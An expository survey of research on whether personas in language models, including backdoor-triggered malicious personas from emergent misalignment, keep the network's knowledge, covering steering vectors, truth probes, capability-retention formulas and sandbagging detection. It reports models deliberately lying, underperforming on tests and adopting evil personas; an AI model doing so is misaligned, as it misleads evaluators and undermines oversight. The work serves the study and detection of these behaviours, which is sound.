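*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper about which parts of an AI system could count as minds, describes a comparison by Sturgeon and colleagues (2026). Models that convincingly played historical figures kept their internal representations of what is true largely intact, whether the role came from a prompt or from ordinary character training. Emergent misalignment changed those representations more broadly. This suggests that when a model is prompted to play Darwin, modern knowledge is still in the network and the character just doesn't express it. The comparison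 is harder to apply to the triggered Hitler, because he is both a historical figure and a product of emergent misalignment.

### Directions in the network that correspond to characters

A network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each layer for each position in a text. A direction is a pattern of change across that list. Researchers can measure how strongly the activations point along a direction. They can also add the direction to the activations, which is called steering, and see how the output changes.

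Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many simpler features, to find which directions matter in emergent misalignment. They applied it to the middle layer of GPT-4o and compared the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activation had increased most, steered with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in training documents. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

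Steering with this feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal actions, but it didn't make the model's answers less factually correct. Steering with a different feature, for sarcasm and satire, did increase factual errors. So a model can become more malicious without becoming less accurate, which gives some support to the view that a malicious character keeps the model's knowledge. The evidence is limited because the experimenters switched the feature on directly, without a trigger, and factual accuracy is only one part of ability.

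The toxic persona feature can also become more active before any misbehaviour shows. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, Wang and colleagues found that the feature was more active on the test questions, but they saw no misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues found that the code-like format could bring out misalignment when 5% of the fine-tuning data was insecure code. The two experiments used different good data, so the match may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if a dormant character leaves traces inside the network.

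A simpler method needs no autoencoder. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait, prompt it to show the opposite, and subtract the average activations:

v = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations with its opposite)

The result, v, is a persona vector. Su and colleagues computed one for evil in Qwen2.5-14B and used it to examine their triggered model. Activations along the vector stayed near baseline without the trigger but increased sharply with it, and the answers with the largest increases were also the most evil. This is some of the most direct evidence that a planted trigger turns on a representation of a character. Su and colleagues call it correlational because they measured the vector in the triggered model without changing it.

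Steering experiments provide causal evidence, although they used models without triggers. Vetter and colleagues reached their 62% by strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model. Fine-tuning that model on bad data reached at most 35%. In three other models, randomly chosen features from the same candidate lists almost never had this effect. The steered Gemma 3 model called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, but it sometimes added that the plans were hypothetical, so even strong steering may leave some of the Assistant in place.

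*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examined when these directions form by extracting persona vectors from OLMo-3-7B, an open model, at different points in its training. The vector for evil was present after 0.22% of pre-training. Adding this early vector to the finished assistant still made it more evil, even though the direction kept changing as pre-training continued.

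After 0.22% of pre-training, a network can write simple coherent text and not much more, so a direction taken from it can't contain the skills that the finished model learned later. If the evil character in the finished model can write good code, that ability must come from the rest of the network. So the direction seems to select the character, and it's hard to see how it could contain the whole character by itself.

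### The Assistant as a place among characters

Anthropic studied what changes in a network when it stops writing as the Assistant, which the evil vector does little to explain. It had three open-weight models play 275 characters, from editor to ghost, and averaged the activations for each character. These averages differed most along a direction that tracks how much a character resembles the Assistant, which Anthropic calls the Assistant Axis. Consultants and analysts are at one end, and hermits and leviathans are at the other. Base models already have a very similar axis, which is associated with human helpers such as therapists and coaches.

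Pushing the activations away from the Assistant persona made models more likely to adopt other personas. They gave themselves new names, invented human childhoods and claimed years of professional experience. When pushed far enough, some wrote mystical prose regardless of the prompt. A trigger with an effect this extreme would presumably produce a character that is bad at fixing Python programs, but a moderate shift need not.

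Ordinary conversation also moves models along the axis. In Anthropic's simulated conversations, coding help kept the models close to the Assistant, while emotional conversations and discussions about the nature of AI moved them away. The models therefore seem to do technical work mostly near the Assistant's end of the axis. A triggered character might be just as good at this work, but we can't infer that from the Assistant's performance.

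Beckmann and Butlin bring these results together by treating persona vectors as "gateway features". They propose that the network already contains many routes from a question to an answer, and that a position along a persona vector determines which are open. They point out that narrow training on insecure code could hardly teach a network what an evil person would say about medicine, politics and dinner guests, so those routes must have existed before the training.

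Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on how a character persists after a conversation has moved on. Qwen 3 32B had drifted into a persona that claimed to be conscious. They edited the stored activations from its earlier replies, shifting them towards the Assistant, but left the text unchanged. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials before the edit and a language model in all ten afterwards. A trigger at the start of a prompt might control a long answer in a similar way, with the network recovering the character from its own earlier activations at each new word.

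How far a learned character spreads may also depend on which layers the training changes. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on unsafe medical advice and measured how often they gave unsafe advice on other subjects, such as home repairs. When they trained only the last three layers, the models could still learn to give bad medical advice, but the behavior spread less to other subjects than when they trained the first three. Training the layers near the output might produce something more like a bad habit in one subject than the change of character that might come from training those near the input. These models had no triggers, so applying the result to triggered characters is a guess.

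### From the trigger to the output

The best evidence on how a network processes a trigger comes from a harmless case. The Gaperon models, a French family of open models, learned during pre-training to switch from English to French or German after a sequence of three Latin words. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the trigger had its own circuits or used the ones the models already had for writing in those languages.

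The researchers studied attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. They ran a model on a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They repeated this for every head to find the ten most important for the trigger. To find the ten most important for ordinary language choice, they used the same procedure with an English opening in place of the fake trigger and a French or German opening in place of the real one.

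The Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages. With ten heads on each list, that means three to six in common. By chance, the index would be below 0.01. So the trigger works largely through heads that the model already used to choose a language.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) complicates this picture by tracing the French trigger through the Gaperon model with 8 billion parameters. In the early layers, many attention heads each help a little to combine the Latin words into one signal at the last position of the prompt. The order of the words hardly matters, since the trigger works at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible orders and 70% of the time in the sixth, a complete reversal. In the final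 layer, a component that processes each position separately does most of the conversion of the signal into French.

Kulumba and colleagues trained a detector to recognise French, and through most of the later middle layers it still classified the text as English. Yet disrupting the activations at the last position in any of these layers stopped the switch to French, so the signal was clearly present in a form that the detector couldn't pick up. The researchers suggest that the signal lies at right angles to the network's normal direction for French, but they also found that this direction is poorly defined in the same layers, so the geometry is uncertain.

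These results are more compatible than they might seem. In this model, the heads that stand out on both of Lasnier and colleagues' lists for French are in the last few of its 32 layers. The model could therefore process a trigger separately in its middle layers and still use its ordinary components for French near the end. That would help preserve its abilities, since it could work out what to say in the usual way and change only the language in the final layers.

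A malicious character probably works differently. Beckmann and Butlin point out that steering with persona vectors is most effective in the central layers and has almost no effect in the late ones. The persona therefore seems to act early enough to influence how the network arrives at an answer, so it could interfere with knowledge and reasoning as well as tone. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful triggers reuse existing mechanisms as language triggers do.

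### Machinery that is available and machinery that is used

If harmful triggers do reuse existing mechanisms, the rest of the network is still available to the character they activate. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that characters largely share the same circuits and differ along only a few directions.

Their image of a gateway also suggests that a persona may not inherit every capability. A persona vector that opens some routes may close others, much as GPT-3 could produce the right physics but gave Pat the wrong answer. The attention heads that a trigger shares with ordinary processing show how the character was selected, but we could find the same overlap whether that character was incompetent or brilliant.

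A more direct test would first identify the components that the network relies on when the Assistant performs a particular skill, such as long multiplication. The experimenter would then add the trigger and confirm that the malicious persona was present. The next step would be to check whether the same components were active and whether disabling them impaired the persona's multiplication as much as the Assistant's. If the persona multiplied badly and those components were inactive, the trigger would have blocked access to a skill that the network still had.

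## How to tell a character that cannot answer from one that will not

Testers who can't examine a network's components have only the persona's answers to go on. They can compare its test scores with and without the trigger, but they need to allow for guessing, because a persona that knew nothing would still get about 25% on a test with four options per question. Subtracting chance from both scores does this:

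capability retention = (triggered score − chance) / (default score − chance)

A persona that does as well as the Assistant gets 1, and one that guesses throughout gets about 0. Suppose the Assistant scores 80% on the four-choice test and the triggered persona scores 62%. Then

retention = (62 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 37/55 ≈ 0.67.

Dividing the raw scores would have given 0.78, but it would also have given 0.31 to a persona that only guessed. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) uses a similar correction for the floor to measure how much of a fine-tuned behaviour survives dilution by unrelated fine-tuning.

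### Two explanations for one score

A retention of 0.67 suggests that the persona has lost a third of what the Assistant knows, but it might have lost nothing. Let k be the share of answers that the persona knows and f the share of those known answers that it deliberately falsifies. If it guesses at random whenever it doesn't know, its accuracy is

A = k(1 − f) + (1 − k)/4.

The first term covers the answers that it knows and gives honestly, and the second covers lucky guesses. For an honest Assistant, f is 0, so an accuracy of 80% means that it knows 73% of the answers. An honest persona that scores 62% knows only 49%. But a persona that knows 73%, just as the Assistant does, gets the same score if

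0.62 = 0.733(1 − f) + 0.067,

which gives f ≈ 0.25. It has all of the Assistant's knowledge and lies about a quarter of it. There are two unknowns and only one equation, so many other combinations also fit. For example, the persona could know every answer and falsify 38% of them.

Substituting the formula for A into the one for retention makes the problem clearer. If k₀ is the share of answers that the Assistant knows, then

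retention = (k/k₀)(1 − 4f/3).

Retention therefore equals the fraction of the Assistant's knowledge that the persona has, but only if the persona never lies. The 4/3 appears because a persona that lies avoids the right answer, which one that guesses would sometimes pick.

Laziness is even harder to detect than lying. A persona that knows 73% of the answers but guesses on a third of those without trying also scores about 62%. Its answers would be indistinguishable from those of an honest persona that knows 49%. Simulated learners, which are models told to answer like a pupil with gaps in their knowledge, raise the same difficulty.

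### Scores below chance

A very low score is more informative. According to the formula, accuracy falls below 25% only if the persona gives wrong answers to more than three quarters of the questions it could answer correctly. If it knew 73% of the answers and got all of those questions wrong on purpose, it would score 7%. Someone guessing on 100 four-choice questions would get 10 or fewer right less than once in a thousand attempts, so a score that low is good evidence that the persona knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

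*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this reasoning from clinical neuropsychology, where examiners use forced-choice tests to detect people who fake an impairment. The reasoning assumes that people who don't know the answer guess evenly among the options. If the wrong options are popular misconceptions, people who sincerely believe them will also score below chance. An honest Victorian persona would also do so on questions where the accepted answer has since changed.

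A score near chance is much weaker evidence of ignorance. When the experimenters told small models to underperform, none of the 12 conditions produced a score significantly below chance. The models tended to favour certain answer positions rather than systematically avoiding the right answer. A model that always chooses option B will score about 25% whatever it knows, provided the correct answers are spread evenly across four options. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), therefore examines which positions a model chooses as well as its accuracy. A sophisticated enough model could still imitate normal results on both measures, according to the paper.

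### The comparison that would isolate the persona

Even if the persona is honest and tries hard, a drop in score from 80% to 62% could have several causes. The fine-tuning may have damaged the network, the trigger may be distracting, or the network may do worse when playing any character it rarely plays. To distinguish these causes, a tester needs scores from the original model and from the fine-tuned model with and without its trigger. The tester also needs scores from a second model, fine-tuned in the same way to adopt a benign persona, such as a cheerful sailor, in response to the same kind of trigger.

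Here is how the comparison might come out, with invented scores:

| Comparison | Difference | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Original model (82%) and fine-tuned model without the trigger (80%) | 2 points | Damage that fine-tuning did to the Assistant |
| Fine-tuned model without the trigger (80%) and with it (62%) | 18 points | Everything that the trigger changes |
| Benign persona with its trigger (74%) and malicious persona with its trigger (62%) | 12 points | The part specific to the malicious persona |

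If the sailor's model also scores 80% without its trigger, 6 of the 18 points come from switching to any unusual persona. The other 12 could still come from lost knowledge or lying.

The two sets of training data must match in everything but malice, including the length of their answers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and more risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers evened out the lengths, more risky advice made the model misaligned again.

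Published studies have made parts of this comparison. The benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* uses matched benign controls and measures capability separately from misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues gave the same system prompts to the original GPT-4.1, to a version trained on secure code, and to versions trained on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Even innocent prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought out misalignment, but only in the versions trained on insecure code, so neither the prompts alone nor training on code in general can explain it.

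But that experiment measured how often answers were harmful, not how often they were correct. Dubiński and colleagues measured accuracy on TruthfulQA, but without the trigger, so their results fill in only the first row of the table.

### Why coherence is not ability

Studies of emergent misalignment usually report a coherence score, but a high score may not show that a persona is still competent. Dubiński and colleagues have GPT-4o rate each answer's coherence from 0 to 100. They instruct it not to judge whether the answer is correct or logical, and add that a completely incorrect answer could still score 100. They also describe an answer worth 100 as free of hallucinations, which somewhat conflicts with that instruction. A persona that fluently explained that the heart pumps air could still score very high. Rao and colleagues give their judge the same instructions.

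Both teams also discard incoherent answers before they calculate the misalignment rate. The usual coherence cut-off is 50, although Dubiński and colleagues raise it to 99 for one format that resembles code. Discarding these answers makes sense for measuring misalignment, because incoherence isn't evidence of malice, but it also removes many of the answers that would show a loss of ability. Suppose a persona gives 100 answers, of which 40 are incoherent and 12 of the rest are harmful. The reported misalignment rate is 12 out of 60, or 20%, which doesn't reflect the persona's failure to give a coherent answer 40% of the time.

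In several experiments, Dubiński and colleagues also exclude answers that contain substantial code, because the questions call for conversation. So when a persona answers an open question with a program, nobody checks whether the program works. To measure ability, a tester would have to keep every answer and grade it for correctness.

### Looking for the truth inside the network

If answers can't separate ignorance from lying, the network's activations might. A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. Experimenters record the activations for statements that they know to be true or false, then find weights w and a constant b for which

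score = w·h + b

is high for true statements and low for false ones. Here h is the list of activations at one layer, and w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. If the probe also works on new statements, the activations contain information about which ones are true, whatever the model writes.

The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. A probe no better than chance gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

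In December 2023, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues published an early test on something like a triggered persona, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models with up to 12 billion parameters to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". For example, Bob treats the most populous city in a region as its capital and accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

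The experimenters trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. If the network had represented only the answer it was about to give, the probes should have followed Bob into error. They mostly kept tracking the truth. To put a number on this, Mallen and colleagues used a ratio of the same shape as the retention formula:

gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it still recovered 75%, with an average AUROC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

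Some of this is unsurprising, because Bob needs the correct sum to get the first digit wrong by exactly one. But he judges film and product reviews only by whether they contain words from a list of positive words, which doesn't require understanding the review. On the hard reviews, the best method recovered 92% of the gap, compared with 81% for addition.

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) found the same pattern in Mamba, a model with a quite different design. So a trigger can change a model's answers while leaving the truth easy to find in its activations. But Bob has no motives and may have little in common with a persona that wants to deceive.

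### Objections to probes

Probes can also pick up a character's opinion by mistake. Some methods use no labelled statements and instead look for any pattern in the activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite values, on the theory that knowledge should have this property. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of a question satisfies this condition equally well. They then added a sentence to each film review saying, at random, that Alice thought it was positive or negative. The methods predicted Alice's opinion and did badly at predicting whether the review itself was positive.

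In a subtler experiment, Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. Nearly half of the probes from one method gave her wrong answer for these texts, even though she had not yet stated it. Testers who used such a probe on a triggered persona might mistake what the persona would say for what the network knows.

Labelled statements don't completely solve the problem. The Assistant is supposed to tell the truth, so a probe trained on its conversations could learn to detect either true statements or the statements the model is supposed to make. The two differ only when a character is supposed to lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret, either 0 or 1, and the model is rewarded for telling the truth to an ally and lying to a rival. Gemma-2-9B learned to lie to the rival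 every time.

A probe trained to read the secret from conversations with the ally got an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival. This is the same as an AUROC of 0.994 for predicting the answer the game requires with the rival, which is always the opposite of the secret. A probe trained on conversations with both the ally and the rival got 1.000 on the same activations. This second probe had about twice as much training data, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair, and because the secret was in the prompt, the probe may just have found a copy of it. Still, the result shows that a failed probe is not evidence that the network has stopped representing the truth or learned to hide it. For a triggered persona, the probe should be trained on prompts both with and without the trigger.

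Even that may not be enough if the network's representations change with the role. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe for factual answers on Gemma 3 27B. They included prompts that declare an "opposite day" and demand false answers, so the probe couldn't simply track the expected reply. They then gave the model scripts in which it discusses its own consciousness or comes to describe itself as a god. The probe still separated true from false answers to general science questions, but its results reversed on the topics of the conversations, where it classified false answers as factual.

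This suggests we should trust a probe more when it tests a malicious persona's knowledge of chemistry than when it tests the persona's beliefs about itself. A more basic limitation is that a probe can find the truth in the network even if the persona has no way to use it. A successful probe therefore shows that the knowledge isn't completely lost, but the persona may still be unable to answer.

### Role-played errors and misaligned beliefs

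Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) address this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* by combining probes with tests of behaviour. They made a model begin with a false claim, then told it that many experts disagree. They also asked questions whose answers depend on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it. They scaled the probe scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

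Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin. Claims a character would have believed, but which we now know are false, moved up the scale by only 0.05. The model stood by these claims 14% of the time and often gave way while staying in character. More intensive character training moved the claims up by 0.12, and the model stood by them 62% of the time.

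Emergent misalignment had a deeper effect on some subjects. Across 13 categories of false statements, an emergently misaligned version of the same Llama model defended 56% when challenged and reasoned consistently from 82%. On the probe's scale, false claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible moved up by 0.28 on average, but neutral falsehoods barely moved. This is some reason to expect a malicious persona to keep ordinary factual knowledge even if its view of history is distorted.

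These were always-on models, and the Llama version gave misaligned answers to only 6% of open questions, so the probes may have been measuring the Assistant much of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn that their probes may track how plausible or coherent a statement is, which is not quite the same as belief.

A model can fail one kind of test and pass another that covers the same knowledge. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness, from small slips to nonsense such as an Eiffel Tower floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The model's answers to new questions on these subjects were about as wrong as the ones it had learned from. But when they offered it the correct answer and a wrong one as options, it still gave the correct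 one a higher probability.

A tester using only open questions would have concluded that this model had lost its knowledge, but the probabilities it assigned to the answer options suggested that much of that knowledge was intact. The truth probe's results matched neither conclusion. The more wrong the training answers were, the less the probe could distinguish answers of that kind from the truth. Testers should ask a triggered persona the same questions in more than one format, since a low score in one format could come from a habit of writing wrong answers.

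The same researchers also found a link between hidden knowledge and misalignment. They chose 12 facts about which the model already had strong beliefs, and trained a separate model on a false version of each. Every model stated its false fact. But the more strongly a probe still favoured the true version, the more often the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The correlation was 0.96, with a fact about Pluto as the one exception.

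Misalignment also depended on how the experimenters produced the training answers. In one version, they instructed the model to assert the falsehood, and in the other they described a world in which it was true. The second version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and the probe showed that models trained on it had come closer to accepting the falsehood.

This is evidence that misalignment, at least when it comes from training on falsehoods, tends to go with knowing the truth and stating something else. It is a correlation across a dozen facts in models without triggers, so it doesn't settle whether the same holds for triggered personas. But it makes deliberate falsehood a more plausible explanation for a malicious persona's low score than it would be from the score alone.

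## How characters set by a prompt compare with the default assistant

Malicious personas are hard to test partly because they may lie. A model prompted to play a ten-year-old has no motive to lie, and testers can compare its answers with those of real ten-year-olds. The prompt also creates the character without retraining the network, so damage from fine-tuning can't explain a low score.

Characters set by a prompt often show more ability than they should. Knowledge leakage is a persona's use of knowledge that the described character could not have, as when a medieval monk mentions bacteria. Leakage should be rare if networks match ability to the character, and constant if every character inherits the network's full capabilities.

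### Pupils who read too well

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compares six language models with 2,359 Norwegian primary-school pupils, using about 72,000 of the pupils' answers to 750 reading comprehension questions. Each model received the same texts and questions, with instructions to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would and a note that the pupil might not always be right. The pupils averaged 68.7%, while the models' averages ranged from 95.6% (Mixtral-8x22B) to 98.5% (Gemini 3.7 Flash). The models still scored far too high when the instructions were in Norwegian.

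Guessing would score 37.8% on this test, because many of the questions are true-or-false. So even if the Assistant would have answered every question correctly, the worst of the simulated pupils had a capability retention of

(95.6 − 37.8) / (100 − 37.8) ≈ 0.93.

The real pupils' average corresponds to a retention of about 0.50.

I think this result is a little less damning than it looks. If 69% of pupils get a question right, the right answer is a typical pupil's most likely answer. A model that perfectly predicted how pupils answer, and always gave the most likely answer, would get that question right every time. Its average could be close to 100% without any leakage. To match real pupils, it would have to get about three questions in ten wrong, which the instruction "answer as a typical pupil" doesn't clearly require. Balog and Bakken got closer to the real scores with a program that lets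 the model note down only a limited number of facts from the text, then makes it answer from those notes.

Leakage is easier to recognise when the prompt spells out what the character knows. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulated children that teachers practise on. Each prompt listed the child's knowledge, misconceptions and way of reasoning. The researchers took 130 conversations in which human annotators had caught the child departing from this profile, and sorted the departures by type. Knowledge or methods that the child shouldn't have had made up 37% of the departures in first-grade addition, 67% in third-grade subtraction and 55% in fifth-grade science. Because the researchers chose only conversations that contained a departure, these percentages don't measure how often simulated children leak.

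Xu and colleagues then replayed the moments at which a simulated child had shown more ability than its character should have. GPT-5.3-chat, which had produced the original subtraction and science conversations, repeated the subtraction violation in 62% of attempts when it saw only the teacher's last question. When it also saw the earlier conversation, the rate was 70% to 90%, depending on how the researchers presented that conversation. In science, the rate rose from 22% to between 33% and 47%. Tests that use isolated questions may therefore overstate how faithfully a model would play a character in use.

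The two studies had different results for more capable models. These models were the least realistic pupils in Balog and Bakken's experiment, but they generally leaked less knowledge in Xu and colleagues' tests. The prompts may explain the difference, because a list of misconceptions gives a capable model something more definite to follow than an age does.

Even a detailed description may not be enough to reproduce one particular person. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to play as 30 individual chess players, and it matched 23% of the moves those players had made. Models trained on the players' own records matched 51%, and Maia-2, a chess network that imitates players of a given strength, matched 45%. A mismatched move could be too good, too bad or simply different, so this is evidence of poor portrayal but not specifically of leakage.

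### Leaks that the text doesn't reveal

When a model plays a pupil, a correct answer can reveal knowledge the pupil shouldn't have. In forecasting, a single answer may not reveal such a leak. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models more than 470 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments, such as who would win an election. Some of the events happened before the models' training data ended and others afterwards. They told the models to use only knowledge available before January 2023, which was before any of the outcomes.

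Each forecast received a Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If the instruction to set aside prior knowledge had fully worked, the models should have done equally well on both groups of questions. It removed only 48% of their advantage on events that were probably covered in their training data. The reduction was 91% for business questions but 33% for politics, perhaps because elections get so much more coverage.

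Li and colleagues checked whether the later questions were just harder by using questions about the last three months of 2024, which fell within the training data of DeepSeek-V3.2 but after that of GPT-5.1. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two did about equally well on events after both models' training data ended. Leakage is therefore a much better explanation than difficulty.

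When Li and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning, over 98% of it made no reference to anything after the cutoff, so reading it would not have revealed that later knowledge was leaking into the answers. The models trained specifically to reason made the fewest such references, yet their leaks were larger than those of the other models.

Product ratings have the same problem, and they also have no correct answer. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) solved this by inventing a twin for each real product. The twin of psyllium husk, a fibre supplement, was "Psyllyer humb". The researchers told each persona that it had never heard of the item, and had personas rate both the real product and its twin from 1 to 7. The network can't have learned anything about the twin, so a difference between the two ratings suggests that the network is using what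 it learned about the real product.

In a separate check, which put 96 questions to each of two models, personas with these instructions never claimed to know the real items. But across five models, they rated real products with good reputations 0.32 points higher than their twins. For products with bad reputations, the average difference was near zero because personas rated hazardous household chemicals 0.57 points below their twins but brands with bad records 0.63 points above theirs. The network's knowledge of the hazards seems to have lowered the chemicals' ratings, while the brands may have been rated higher merely because their names sounded familiar.

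A leak of 0.32 is modest compared with the result of a related version of the experiment, in which expert personas allowed to use their knowledge rated the good products about 2.1 points higher than uninformed personas rated the twins. Lee and colleagues also did not compare the personas with people, and a person who had never heard of either product might still prefer the name that sounds less made up.

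### Models that respect a character's limits

So far, networks seem unable to suppress knowledge. The strongest evidence to the contrary comes from *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026). In a typical scene, a character in a game overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. The prompt gives the model the Spanish sentence and a list of the languages the character speaks, which doesn't include Spanish. A companion then asks what the mechanics said.

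Each scene has a twin with a different object and place. Zhang counted how often replies mentioned their own scene's secret and subtracted how often they mentioned the twin's, which cancels out lucky guesses. A result of 100 points would mean every reply revealed the secret.

Eleven open-weight models badly leaked information the character shouldn't have had, averaging 67 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear. Most of them correctly answered a separate question about what the character could perceive, but they leaked just as much in the scenes where they got that question right. In one reply, the character complains of not understanding a word and then refers to the parking lot the speaker had mentioned.

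By contrast, most of the proprietary models leaked little. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 leaked by at most 1 point in the four main conditions, Claude Opus 5.5 by at most 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by at most 9. Their characters passed the information on about 99% of the time when they could hear and understand it, so the low leakage wasn't just a general reluctance to share. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which leaked by up to 36 points. The results for the other proprietary models are hard to reconcile with the idea that every character automatically inherits everything the network can work out.

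However, this restraint can depend on details that shouldn't matter. Gemma-4-31B leaked no unheard speech with one prompt format but leaked by 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene data, so testing a single format could have been misleading. Changing the character's description raised Qwen3.8-27B's leakage from 9 points to 68. Changing four features of the prompt together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 0.5 to 13, though the other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point.

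More reasoning helped in one case, where high reasoning effort cut Claude Sonnet 5.5's leak for unknown languages from 26 points to 3. This is the opposite of the pattern in forecasting. Reasoning may have helped here because Zhang's prompts contain a single secret and state who can perceive it, so a model that thinks for longer can check its reply against that rule. A forecaster who must forget two years of news has no such list to check, and neither does a Victorian character or the Hitler persona. The good results for secrets in the prompt may therefore not carry over to these characters.

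### Whether withheld knowledge is absent or unused

GPT-6 Sol knows Spanish even when a character it plays doesn't mention the mirror. Zhang asked every model to translate the sentences in a separate prompt, and the proprietary ones got both the object and the place right in at least 92% of scenes. The Assistant can therefore use this knowledge, but the character might not be able to, if playing someone who knows no Spanish stops the network from translating the sentence.

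To find out, researchers have to look inside a network while it imitates a weak player. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) did this with Maia-2 in *Playing Dumb*. The network receives a chess position and a player's rating (higher means stronger) and predicts the move a player with that rating would make, including mistakes. Changing the rating changes the character but not the network's parameters. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but finds the best move at higher ones.

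Researchers trained probes to detect 172 chess concepts in the network's activations, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. If the network didn't represent threats when imitating a weak player, the probes should have failed at low ratings. But they were about 96% accurate at all ratings, and accuracy on a typical concept varied by only about half a percentage point between ratings. The network therefore still represented the threat when it played a move that didn't address it.

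Next, Jiao and colleagues tried to recover the good moves. In one experiment, they amplified the internal features most associated with the relevant concept. In another, they retrained only the last layer, which converts the activations into a move.

| Player's rating | Best move, original network | With concept features amplified | With retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
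| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The retraining probably didn't teach the network better chess, because the last layer can only weight and add information that is already in the activations. When trained only on activations from the highest rating, the layer still found the best move 80.0% of the time at the lowest. The beginner's activations evidently contained most of the information in the expert's, in much the same form. However, a layer retrained on positions about one concept did not generally help with the others.

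So the weak player had knowledge it didn't use, at least for the concepts Jiao and colleagues tested. Those concepts all describe the current board. The finding may not extend to calculating several moves ahead, which a network could skip altogether when it plays as a beginner. Jiao and colleagues also caution that language models might not work this way. If triggered personas do resemble Maia-2's beginners, a low score would offer little protection, because a small change to the network could restore most of the missing skill.

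### Experts who do worse

Prompts can also make a model less accurate than the Assistant, sometimes by asking for more skill. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, put descriptions of experts in the prompts of six models. On MMLU, a four-choice test of knowledge in many academic subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest description and 66.3% with a long one. Correcting for guessing, the capability retention of the long version was

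(66.3 − 25) / (71.6 − 25) ≈ 0.89,

and that of the short one was about 0.92.

They also gave the models open-ended tasks, which another language model graded out of ten. On these tasks, the long expert descriptions raised the average score by 0.65 points for extracting information from a text, 0.60 for science and engineering and 0.40 for reasoning, but lowered it by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for the humanities and 0.10 for mathematics. In one example, Mistral-7B correctly worked out the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice when it had no persona, but miscounted the outcomes and got the problem wrong when given a mathematics expert persona.

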